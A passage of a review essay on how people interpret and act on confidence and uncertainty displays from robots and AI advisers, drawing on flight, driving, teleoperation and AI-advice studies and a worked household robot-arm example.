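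In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the runs in which reliability dropped. Operators switched modes 400 times, in either direction, and only 39 of these switches followed a warning. They therefore seem to have decided mostly from what they saw the robot do, or from how busy they were. The warnings were of limited value anyway because they came after the mistake.

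Among people who did switch after a warning, those who had let more warnings accumulate reported less trust in the robot (correlation −0.40) but spent more of the run in full autonomy (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people facing repeated failures couldn't tell the robot's errors from their own and settled for the easier way of driving. But the link with autonomy may arise simply because the researchers made only the autonomous mode unreliable, so anyone who stayed in it longer would have heard more warnings. Either way, these people kept relying on a robot they said they distrusted, which a trust questionnaire alone would have missed.

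In 2013, Desai and colleagues tested a display that showed a robot's confidence during the run. Yanco, a co-author, summarises the experiment in a lecture (*Designing Robots for Humans*). Participants drove a robot whose reliability varied, 12 without the display and 16 with it. Their pay depended on their time, collisions, wrong turns and whether they completed the secondary tasks.

People with the display shared control with the robot more appropriately. They also switched modes more often and reported a higher workload, but their trust was no different. Measuring trust alone would have missed these effects. Yanco recommends giving such feedback only when the robot is failing, so that operators don't have to pay attention to it the rest of the time.

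However, the mean age was 37 in the group without the display and 22 in the group with it, and younger people might switch modes more readily whatever the screen shows. With so few participants, the experiment is better evidence that confidence displays can change behaviour without changing trust than of the size of the benefit.

A project report listed on Grantome, a site that catalogues research grants, is more positive about trust. It says status feedback can improve trust but also increases workload. The project also found that operators trusted the robot more when they knew less about what was happening around it. This is worrying for home robots, because an owner in the next room knows very little about what is happening around the arm.

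### Pilots with an icing aid

A robot's average success rate may be accurate but still a poor guide to whether to watch its next attempt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) compared average and current confidence in a flight simulator, using a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft but was sometimes wrong. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence update continually.

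Pilots shown updated confidence had significantly fewer ice-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals matter because a robot's supervisor can also change a decision after making it. An owner who walked away when the display showed 95% confidence could come back if they noticed it fall to 60% as the arm lifted the glass.

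Under the watching rule, the pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability had to use the same p for every approach. If an aid is right 95% of the time in familiar conditions and 60% in unfamiliar ones, an average of 85% is too low for the familiar cases and much too high for the others. But these pilots were professional instructors who already knew how to handle ice, so when they saw from the updated confidence that they should doubt the aid, they could do something better than follow it.

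The information also has to be accurate. In an earlier simulator experiment, 27 pilots flew with no icing aid, with one that gave the location of the ice, or with one that gave instructions for responding to it. Both aids helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, particularly if they had been given instructions. A kitchen arm that displays "no need to watch" would also be giving an instruction, and its owner would have less reason to check than if it displayed "80% sure of the grip".

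### Uncertainty displays in automated cars

Automated driving poses a similar problem but leaves less time to respond. The person can do something else while the car drives itself, but must take over if the system can't cope. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) displayed a simple drawing of an uncertain face on the dashboard in unclear situations. Drivers who saw it kept a longer time to collision, the number of seconds before the car would hit an obstacle at its current speed.

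Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed drivers degrees of uncertainty with seven bars instead of a face. Drivers with the bars spent more time on other tasks than drivers without them, yet took control faster when they needed to. The display seems to have helped them choose when to look away.

Showing uncertainty raised trust in the study by Beller and colleagues but lowered it in the one by Helldin and colleagues (*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, 2026). Takeovers improved in both, so a change in average trust is weak evidence of whether a display works. It is better to test whether trust rises and falls with the car's reliability, as Lee and See recommend.

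Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, measured this with 34 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for about 20 minutes while the driver searched for targets on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility from about 1,000 metres to 90, which would make a real car's sensors less reliable. Half the drivers saw a beating heart on the dashboard, with a number that rose from 50 beats a minute in clear conditions to 140 in thick fog. The screen also flashed red when the rate increased.

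At the end of the drive, the car approached a stopped vehicle in thick fog and alerted the driver to take over with seven seconds left. At 70 mph, a car covers about 220 metres in that time, so the stopped vehicle was still well beyond what the driver could see.

| | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
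| Time until the driver first steered or used a pedal | 2.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

Drivers with the heartbeat avoided the stopped vehicle with more time to spare and swerved less sharply, but they didn't clearly react faster. The difference in the last row wasn't statistically significant.

Eye tracking suggests why. During the last 40 seconds before the takeover, when the fog was thick, drivers with the heartbeat spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than in the clear 40 seconds before that, and their time on the tablet task fell by about as much. Drivers without the heartbeat didn't change how they divided their attention, although they could see the same fog through the windscreen. Their trust ratings didn't change with the fog either, while the heartbeat group's fell as it thickened and rose as it cleared.

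This is some of the best evidence that people can read a graded signal and adjust their monitoring to match. But part of the effect may come from the instructions, because the researchers explained the heartbeat display to the people who would see it, which may have taught them that the car could have trouble in fog. Testing the display alone would require giving both groups that information.

The experiment also included only one takeover, and the heartbeat was at its maximum when it happened, so the experiment tested only a correct warning. A driver who has learned to look at the road when the heart beats fast might be slow to respond if the car failed at 50 beats a minute. An owner would face the same risk from an arm that shows 98% before an attempt that is likely to fail.

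### Attention spent on the display

The heartbeat also had drawbacks. Before the takeover, drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at it. They solved fewer search tasks than the other group, even in clear conditions. They rated the work as more effortful and complained about having to keep checking the display for changes. They did not rate it as more frustrating, and their own heart rates did not differ from the other group's.

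A display in the driver's line of sight might reduce the need to look down. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018), 46 people looked at pictures of markings overlaid on a road and ranked three levels of each of 11 visual cues. Hue gave the most consistent results. In two online video studies of automated driving, with 280 and 238 participants, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) also found that colour conveyed uncertainty best.

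Pilot participants struggled with the ideas of system uncertainty and reliability, so Kunze and colleagues asked people to order the pictures by urgency instead. Urgency may be easier to judge because it is closer to what a driver has to decide. However, it depends on the stakes as well as the chance of failure. With the watching costs used above, an 80% chance of success would be urgent for the glass (L = 40) but not for a plastic cup (L = 4), which would be worth watching only if p were below 37.5%. To display urgency, a robot would therefore need information about what its owner cares about.

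We can estimate how much attention a display is worth with the watching rule. Suppose that half of the arm's attempts have a 98% chance of success and the other half 86%, but the owner can't tell them apart without the display. The average is 92%, so an owner who knows only that should watch every attempt. The figures below include both the cost of watching and the losses that still occur:

| What the owner does | Average cost per attempt |
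|---|---|
| Watches every attempt, without a display | 2.64 |
| Reads the display correctly and watches only the 86% attempts | 1.96 |
| Reads 86% as 95% and never watches | 3.20 |

The display saves the careful reader 0.68 units per attempt, so it is worth having only if checking it takes fewer units than that. An owner who misreads 86% as 95% is worse off with the display than without it, even though every number on it is correct.

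### Too little intervention and too much

Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013) analysed an experiment in which people supervised several robots in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. An automatic planner directed the robots, and operators took manual control when they lost trust in it. Operators who rarely intervened performed worst. Those who intervened the most performed no better than those who intervened moderately, and reported a higher workload.

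This fits the watching rule, since some interventions prevent a loss and others only take up time. It doesn't prove that moderate intervention caused the better results, because operators chose how often to step in, and the most skilled may also have been best at choosing when. Telling someone who rarely intervenes to do it more often might not help if they pick the wrong moments.

When an owner has several robots, watching one means neglecting the others, so c depends on what else needs attention. Suppose the owner has two arms, one with an 88% chance of success and the other with 80%, holding equally valuable glasses. Both are below the original 93.75% threshold, but an owner who can watch only one should choose the second. If they misread the 80% as 90%, they will watch the first arm instead and lose an average of 2.56 units, even though 90% is also below the threshold. People who have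 to divide their attention therefore need to rank the robots by reliability correctly, as well as know which ones are unreliable.

### A robot that says it is 78% confident

Supervisors sometimes have to decide whether to protect themselves rather than whether to take control. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes an experiment in which people searched buildings with a simulated reconnaissance robot. The robot entered each building first and judged whether it was safe. The person then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took time but worked against every threat. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the game.

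There were eight versions of the robot, and each person completed three missions of eight buildings with the same one. The robot was either always right or right 80% of the time, because a faulty camera missed threats such as armed people. It gave one of four kinds of report:

- only its assessment, such as "I think the place is safe"
- the assessment and its confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment"
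- the assessment and readings from two sensors
- the assessment and readings from three sensors

Both the robot's ability and the type of report affected people's trust, how often they followed its advice and how often they chose correctly. With the unreliable robot, better explanations went with better decisions. People put more trust in the robot that was always right, but they didn't necessarily match its perfect score, because they made a mistake every time they overruled it.

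The watching rule applies to the decision to wear the gear, with e = 1 because the gear always works. If the robot is correctly 78% confident that a building is safe, the gear is worthwhile if death is more than about 4.5 times as bad as the delay. At 95% confidence, the threshold is 20 times. Someone who cares a great deal about surviving would wear the gear in both cases, so misreading 78% as 95% wouldn't affect them. A player in a hurry who treats death as ten times as bad as the delay would wear it at 78% but not at 95%, so the misreading would change their decision.

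The unreliable robot sometimes called a dangerous building safe but never called a safe one dangerous. Suppose it assesses ten buildings, calls six safe and is wrong about two of those six. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but only 67% of its "safe" reports are correct, while all of its "dangerous" ones are. A person who applied the 80% to both kinds of report would take too many risks after "safe" and might ignore some correct warnings. Sensor readings could help because they let the person notice which kinds of threat the robot misses, whereas a single confidence figure doesn't identify the faulty camera.

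Gurney and colleagues also found that people who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity, even after accounting for which version they used and how often they followed its advice. The robot gave its right and wrong recommendations in an order fixed in advance. A trust questionnaire at the end of a mission may therefore partly measure how well the person's own decisions turned out. Likewise, an owner who happens to be close enough to catch a glass the arm drops might think better of the arm than one who finds the pieces.

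### Steering a robot through a delay

*Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of uncertainty are worth showing to someone who is already in control. Twenty-four novices drove a simulated rover over moon-like terrain with a delay of 2.56 seconds between pressing a key and seeing the result, the shortest possible round-trip time for a signal between the Earth and the Moon. People driving with such a delay often make a small movement and wait to see what happens before making another.

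Everyone drove with the delayed video alone and with each of three added displays. The network display showed when each command would take effect. The path display showed the route the rover would follow if nothing disturbed it. The envelope display added a shaded area around that route to show how far wheel slip, slopes and other disturbances could push the rover off course in the worst case.

| | Video only | Network | Path | Envelope |
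|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to finish, in seconds | 199 | 204 | 138 | 185 |
| Median number of long pauses | 5 | 8.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mental demand (0 to 20) | 13.2 | 12.1 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Drivers who ran out of time | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Only the path display made people significantly faster. The envelope made driving less mentally demanding, but it didn't reliably shorten the drive or reduce the number of pauses. The network display had no measurable benefit for drive time, mental demand or pauses, even though people gave it a higher average rating for understanding than the video alone. One participant said it helped them understand what would happen but didn't help them control the robot.

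Cardinaels and colleagues describe the path display as addressing uncertainty about the rover's trajectory. It did this by predicting the trajectory, without showing how uncertain the prediction was. The envelope display showed a margin of error as a shaded area, which some people found too wide to steer by. One person ended up looking mainly at the middle of the shaded area, using it much like a path.

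Showing the margin of error may still be useful. The researchers measured speed, not accuracy, and cliffs and boundaries kept the rover from straying far from the route. The display is most useful when leaving the route has serious consequences, and one participant did use it to see whether the rover might hit a rock. The shaded area that showed the margin also marked the worst case without giving probabilities, so people couldn't tell whether the rover was likely to reach the edge or almost never would.

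The comparison suggests that a number on the screen may be enough for the owner of a kitchen arm to decide whether to stay and watch, but not to know what to do while watching. If the screen also showed where the arm was about to move, the owner could put a hand in the right place. Similarly, in the chair-assembly study described earlier, people stopped misreading which leg the robot was reaching for once they could see its planned position.

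### When a robot could have asked for help and didn't

An owner who knows that a robot can say "I'm not sure" and ask for help may take its silence as a sign of confidence. Yanco's advice to give feedback only when a robot is failing would encourage this interpretation, because no feedback would then mean that all is well.

No experiment described here tests whether people take a robot's silence as a sign of competence. The slalom study comes nearest. Its operators made about nine out of ten mode switches without a preceding warning, so they weren't simply waiting for one before switching. But the warnings in that study announced errors that had already happened. People might judge a robot differently if it could have asked for help beforehand and didn't.

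How much an owner should infer from silence depends on how many failures the robot misses. The failure detector by Römer and colleagues, described earlier, can run with two types of threshold. If the arm succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, then:

| Type of threshold | Failures without an alarm | Successes without an alarm | Success rate when silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | 1.8 | 52 | 97% |
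| Fewer false alarms | 5.6 | 67.2 | 92% |

For the glass in the watching example, the owner needs a 93.75% chance of success before leaving. Only silence from the more sensitive detector would justify leaving, but someone who saw only that no alarm had sounded couldn't tell the two robots apart. These alarms also come during an attempt, so the owner could rely on silence only while staying within earshot and close enough to act.

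A robot like the one Ren and colleagues built asks only about what its owner wants, so its silence isn't evidence that its arm can carry out the task.

An experiment could measure the effect by showing everyone the same robot and having it make the same attempts without asking for help. Half of the participants would know that it can ask, and the other half would think that it can't. Before each attempt, participants would estimate its chance of success and choose whether to watch, at a small cost. If those who knew it could ask gave higher estimates and watched less often, researchers could compare their estimates with the robot's success rate when it doesn't ask, to see whether the extra trust was justified.

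## What people learn from wrong confidence, and what helps them read it better

An owner who relies on what a robot arm displays, or on its displaying nothing, eventually sees whether its attempts succeed. If the confidence was wrong, the owner might learn to discount it, or be put off using a robot that is still useful. Most of the evidence comes from people using AI advice on a screen, where researchers can deliberately make the confidence wrong.

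### Confidence that is ten points off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people which of three American cities a photo showed. Each person answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, slightly less often than the AI.

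In the first experiment, 126 people worked through ten practice photos without learning which answers were correct. They then said whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one judged this correctly, and guessing would have produced about 14 in each group. Most people thought the confidence was about right.

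A second experiment, with another 126 people, gave them much more help. Before the practice photos, the researchers told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They learned the correct answer after each photo and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the problem. In both experiments, everyone went on to 30 more photos without feedback:

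| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted, not told | Accuracy gained, not told | Advice adopted, told | Accuracy gained, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

People who weren't told about the error relied on the displayed confidence. Those shown 80% accepted more wrong advice, and those shown 60% rejected more correct advice. When the displayed confidence was ten points too high or too low, they missed at least a third of the accuracy they could have gained from the AI.

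Telling people that the AI's confidence was wrong didn't significantly improve their accuracy. When they knew the AI was overconfident, they accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. They lost trust in its answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as good as before. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an overconfident AI as they would an arrogant coworker.

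The wording of the warning may also have contributed. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that shows 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a displayed 80% would get 60%, which is below their own 65%, and would sensibly keep their own answer. Subtracting the correct ten points would give 70%, which is still above 65%. This doesn't explain the underconfident group, who had reason to think better of the AI and still adopted less than half of its advice.

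An owner who learns only that the arm's percentages tend to be too high could overcorrect in the same way. Telling the owner that attempts marked 80% have succeeded 70% of the time would at least give the size of the error.

### After a run of confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to study how people's trust in an AI changes from one answer to the next. People saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so people couldn't know the answers and had to rely on the displayed confidence. For each question, they decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the outcome.

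For the control group, the AI's confidence was useful throughout, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. A second group saw ten questions like these, then five wrong answers shown with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. After the five errors, they earned 4.0 cents per question, and the control group earned 5.2.

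Five right answers shown with low confidence hurt people's betting less than confident errors did, and left earnings at 4.2 cents per question. Warren and colleagues likewise found in a chatbot experiment that confident errors were especially damaging to trust.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. Five errors lowered them by 1.4 cents, and seven or nine did not lower them further. In the group that saw five errors, the average bet was 5.4 cents up to the 40th question and 5.3 cents after it, while the share of correct judgements rose from 86% to 90%. People got better again at reading the confidence, but they did not bet more on their judgements. The owner of a kitchen arm might similarly learn which attempts are safe and still watch all of them.

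Some of this caution was reasonable. The game's rules imply that by question 15, people in the second group had seen, on average, fewer than three right answers and five wrong ones given with confidence of 70% or more. By the end they had seen about 14 right and 5 wrong. Answers with that much confidence had therefore been right only a third of the time by question 15 and about three-quarters of the time by the end, whereas in the control group they were always right. Nobody told the second group that the fault was over. Still, their bets did not increase as the evidence in the AI's favour grew.

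Mistrust also spread from one kind of question to another. When the AI was confidently wrong about only mathematics or only trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents for that kind of question and by 0.53 cents for the other. Similarly, an owner who sees the arm drop a glass after displaying high confidence may start to supervise it when it folds towels, even if it folds them as well as ever.

### Why a robot gives its owner less to learn from

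The betting game gave people 60 outcomes in less than seven minutes on average, but a kitchen arm produces them far more slowly. Suppose the arm succeeds in only 80% of the attempts it marks as 90% likely to succeed. An owner would need to see about 70 such attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting this, with no more than a 5% risk of wrongly faulting an accurate display. At two a day, that would take five weeks, and about 14 of the attempts would fail. Few owners would keep count for that long, or keep using the arm after so many failures.

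As with the warning gestures described earlier, owners who steady a cup also don't find out whether the robot would have managed without help. They are most likely to step in when an attempt looks risky, so they learn least about those attempts.

The manufacturer may also retrain the policy in the meantime. Suppose 16 of 20 attempts succeeded before an update and 18 of 20 after it. The combined rate of 85% may describe neither version, but an owner who counts only the attempts since the update has just 20 to judge from. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) point out in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that frequent updates can lead people to accept or reject an AI's advice at the wrong times, even if the updates improve its overall performance.

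*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that repeated use alone doesn't correct people's trust. In four experiments, people talked repeatedly with advisers of differing quality, and adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when the researchers told them the correct answers. When people were unsure of a topic, advisers were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones.

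A robot's owner often gets such feedback without effort, because a broken cup is hard to miss. But a hairline crack or a dish in the wrong cupboard may go unnoticed for weeks, and the owner will count those attempts as successes.

The evidence is also limited by low stakes. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a long-term study of gig drivers using AI decision aids, notes that research on trust under uncertainty has generally relied on hypothetical or low-stakes situations. People may learn less from losing a 10-cent bet than from losing a good glass, or they may be less frightened by it.

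### Practice with feedback

Researchers still have no agreed guidelines for communicating uncertainty, according to *CURE2026*, the outline of a workshop on the subject (Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues, 2026). But researchers have tested several ways to help people read it.

Practice is one thing that can help people read wrong confidence better. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people repeatedly predicted whether an AI's response was correct from its confidence alone. The AI was overconfident for some people and underconfident for others. In the hardest condition, higher confidence meant lower accuracy. People's predictions improved steadily in every condition. This is good evidence that people can learn to read a wrong display, at least when they have one number to follow, regular feedback and a system that stays the same.

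Feedback seems to help less when people have to give the probability themselves. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reviews earlier findings that telling people the right answer after each judgement doesn't make their own probabilities better calibrated. Its experiment tested whether seeing an AI's probabilities would. Three hundred novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They were shown the correct answer after each of the first 100 images and an AI's prediction after each of the next 100, then judged a final set with no help.

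The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw percentages that were well calibrated to this accuracy, so most were close to 0% or 100%. A second group saw the AI's original, more cautious percentages, and a third saw only its yes-or-no predictions. Only the group that saw the cautious percentages became better calibrated. Its calibration error, measured as an average squared gap, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors barely changed.

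People in the cautious group had learned to give less extreme answers in general. Their accuracy improved about as much as everyone else's, so they hadn't learned which cells were hard to judge.

Reading the arm's display is more like the task in *Learning to Trust*, because the owner has to learn how often a displayed number is right. Looking at a cup and judging whether it will fall is more like judging cells, and practice may improve it less.

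A manufacturer could let owners practise on recordings of the robot. Each clip would show the start of an attempt with the displayed percentage, pause while the owner predicted the outcome, and then play the rest. An owner could watch 60 attempts in one sitting without the robot breaking anything in their home. The clips would need to include failures at their true frequency, and owners would need new clips whenever the robot was retrained. None of the studies described here tried this with a robot.

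### Guidance on where the system is weak

A short phrase can explain what a confidence number means. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy told people that the AI's prediction was correct "N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". This wording specifies both the event and the group of cases, as Gigerenzer and colleagues' work on rain forecasts suggests an explanation should. Everyone who was shown the AI's confidence saw it in this form, so the study can't show how much the wording helped.

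Even a clear number may not help people work with an AI or understand it better. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025), in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, tested uncertainty displays designed with people's numeracy and familiarity with the format in mind. Compared with showing only the AI's recommendations, these displays did not improve the joint performance of person and AI or people's mental models of the AI.

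The researchers then added guidance about what people and the AI could each do. This significantly increased correct self-reliance (relying on one's own judgement when that is right) and somewhat improved joint performance. In exploratory analyses, the difficulty and type of case seemed to matter more than people's numeracy or familiarity with the format.

The paper's title suggests why the guidance helped. A low percentage gives a person reason to doubt the AI, but it doesn't tell them whether their own judgement is better. For the kitchen arm, useful guidance might be "The camera often misjudges the edges of clear glasses, which you can see better than it can." The owner would then know which attempts to take over, and why. Failure descriptions could supply similar information by showing what goes wrong, as could questions that reveal what the robot hasn't learned.

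Such signals have to point to the right cases. In a study reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged an AI's confidence and accuracy in a shared puzzle task. Hedged language influenced their decisions, but it helped only when it was accurately targeted. The researchers also found that using the AI model's own estimate of its uncertainty as the signal could do more harm than good. A warning about clear glasses would similarly mislead an owner if the arm now handled glasses well but struggled with metal mugs.

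### Better trust without better decisions

People can learn to trust an AI at the right times and still make no better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had 72 people predict whether individuals in a 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight attributes such as age and occupation. Participants made a prediction, received some information about the AI, and then chose whether to use its prediction or their own. They were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

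Without confidence scores, people were about equally likely to switch to the AI's prediction however confident the AI was. With the scores, they switched much more often when its confidence was above 80%. Their trust was better calibrated, but their final predictions were not significantly more accurate.

The researchers attribute this to people and the AI finding the same profiles difficult. People were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so when a low score led them to reject its prediction, they usually had nothing better to replace it with. When the score was high, they mostly agreed with the AI already.

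To see how this works, suppose half of the cases are high-confidence ones, in which the AI is right 95% of the time, and half are low-confidence ones, in which it is right 55% of the time. Two people both follow the AI when its confidence is high and use their own judgement when it is low:

| | Finds the same cases hard | Knows something the AI doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy in low-confidence cases | 50% | 70% |
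| Overall accuracy when always following the AI | 75% | 75% |
| Overall accuracy when following it only at high confidence | 72.5% | 82.5% |

Both people respond to the AI's confidence in the same way, but only the second benefits. The first would do better to ignore it and always follow the AI.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some participants this kind of advantage by hiding a person's marital status from the AI and telling participants they had done so. It made no significant difference. Marital status was the AI's most important attribute, but the AI was only about one percentage point less accurate without it, so participants may have gained very little. The study also had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

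Nine more people saw an explanation instead of the score, in the form of a chart showing how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction. The chart didn't help them distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones. It showed the AI's reasons, but people would have had to work out for themselves how much doubt those reasons implied.

The matched wording in chatbots described earlier also improved people's judgements of reliability but not their choices. Knowing that a robot's confidence is low is more useful to the owner of a kitchen arm, who can usually shelve the cup by hand instead. If the task involves a jar on a shelf the owner can't reach, knowing this would only prepare them for a mess.

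### Why a calibrated number can still mislead

An owner usually forms an impression of an attempt before looking at the screen. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) studied what happens when someone combines such an impression with an AI's confidence. They assumed that a rational person becomes more willing to act as their own impression becomes more favourable or the AI's confidence rises. They proved that this sensible rule can fail even when the AI is perfectly calibrated.

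Their proof contains a small construction that also fits the kitchen. Suppose the owner chooses between letting the arm try and shelving the cup by hand. Wrongly letting it try is as bad as wrongly stopping it, so the owner should let it try whenever success is more than 50% likely. Six situations are equally common, and the table gives the arm's true chance of success in each:

| Owner's own confidence in the arm | Arm shows 40% | Arm shows 50% | Arm shows 80% |
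|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The arm's display is perfectly calibrated, since each column averages to the number on the screen. The owner's impression is informative too, because the arm's average success rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as the owner becomes more confident.

The trouble is in the middle column. The arm might show 50% both for metal mugs, which look slippery to the owner but are easy to grip, and for clear glasses, which look easy but are hard for the camera to detect. The owner should let the arm try the mugs but not the glasses. With the same number on the screen, they would have to trust the arm when their own confidence is medium and not when it is high. Someone who goes by "the surer we both are, the better" would never find this rule.

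With the ideal rule, the owner makes the right choice 80% of the time. An owner who never trusts the arm less when it is more confident does best by letting it try with the glasses too, and is then right (5 × 80% + 20%) / 6 = 70% of the time.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore add a condition, which they call human alignment. Let h be the person's own confidence and b the displayed confidence. Whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′, the display should satisfy

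P(success | h, b) ≤ P(success | h′, b′)

Human-aligned calibration requires ordinary calibration and one further condition. If neither the person's own confidence nor the displayed confidence goes down, the true chance of success must not go down either. When this condition holds, simply trusting higher values more can lead to the best decisions. If a display breaks the condition only slightly, a person who trusts values this way can still decide nearly as well.

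A designer can meet the condition by calibrating the display separately for each level of the person's confidence, a technique called multicalibration. In the example, the arm would ask for the owner's impression, then show 20% for the glasses and 80% for the mugs. The owner could follow the screen and be right 80% of the time.

This takes more data, because the manufacturer needs a record of successes and failures for six combinations instead of three displayed values. The arm also needs a measure of what the owner thinks. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found that only 10 modelled the person's side of the uncertainty, mostly through coarse measures.

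The 2023 paper supported the theory with existing data from four tasks. People with AI assistance outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task with the best alignment. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran an experiment with 703 people and one game.

In each round, the computer picked a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. People saw 21 of the cards and stated how confident they were that the picked card was red. They then saw the AI's percentage and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design in three of the groups. The researchers varied its alignment by biasing which 21 cards people saw.

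Alignment mattered most when a person's first guess was the poorer choice. In those rounds, people in the two better-aligned groups then made the better choice at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the worst-aligned group. But the groups had also seen different selections of cards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the display.

A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its cards were chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI separately for four levels of human confidence, using data from 302 other people. The largest violation of the alignment condition fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people made the better choice about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. The measured gain from changing the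 display alone is small so far, though the researchers expect more data and finer recalibration to increase it.

### Adjusting the display to suit the reader

A more direct fix would be to change the number to offset a known misreading. If the owner always takes ten points off, as in the earlier example, a designer could show 80% when the arm succeeds 70% of the time. This idea has some support from a finding by Vodrahalli and colleagues, cited by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, that people sometimes make better decisions with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones.

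The obvious objection is that the screen now shows a false level of confidence. Li and colleagues accept that the motive may be good but warn that developers could use such adjustments to steer people into harmful choices, particularly when the stakes are high or someone has an interest in the outcome. For example, a company that wants its robot arm to seem independent could describe any increase in displayed confidence as a correction for nervous owners.

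A second objection is that the adjustment will stop working as people learn, and *Learning to Trust* shows that they can. Whether it does depends on what they learn from. If the adjustment exactly matches the owner's discount, the owner expects 70% and sees 70%, so the outcomes give them no reason to change how they read the display. But they may read in the manual that 80% means 80 cups in 100, or get used to an unadjusted display on another robot, and then expect 80% from an arm that succeeds 70% of the time. They may also discover the adjustment itself, and Li and colleagues' second experiment suggests that they could then lose trust in the arm's abilities as well as its numbers.

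The adjustment also fails for anyone who interprets the displayed percentage differently from the owner. If the owner's partner takes percentages literally, the partner's estimate is ten points too high from the first day, and the two of them would need different numbers on the same screen.

Defenders of adjustment can reply that a true number is little use to someone who predictably misreads it. An owner who sees 70% and believes 60% is still misinformed. Designers also can't avoid influencing people, since they have to choose the wording, rounding and colours. In the blood-cell experiment, people learned more from percentages that understated the AI's reliability than from accurate ones.

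Yet the researchers who ran that experiment oppose covertly misreporting uncertainty. They want the calibrated probability to remain available, and any signal altered for teaching to have a disclosed purpose and oversight. This seems right for a home robot. The reply shows that designers should care about what people end up believing, but they can influence those beliefs without changing the number. Saying "About 70 of 100 cups like this one reach the shelf" may correct the misreading by itself, and practice can correct more of it.

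Human alignment largely avoids deception. In the card game, the AI's calibration error was about the same after realignment (0.033) as before (0.036), so its percentages were still accurate, but for narrower groups of cases. The arm would still have to tell its owner that its number already takes their impression into account. Otherwise, an owner who saw 20% for a clear glass but felt sure that glasses are easy might raise the estimate again.

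A robot could also avoid giving a false message by showing its actual confidence as a percentage and conveying urgency separately, with advice such as "worth watching" that takes the stakes into account. But the pilots who received instructions from a faulty icing aid did worse than those who received only information, so the owner should be able to see the percentage behind the advice.
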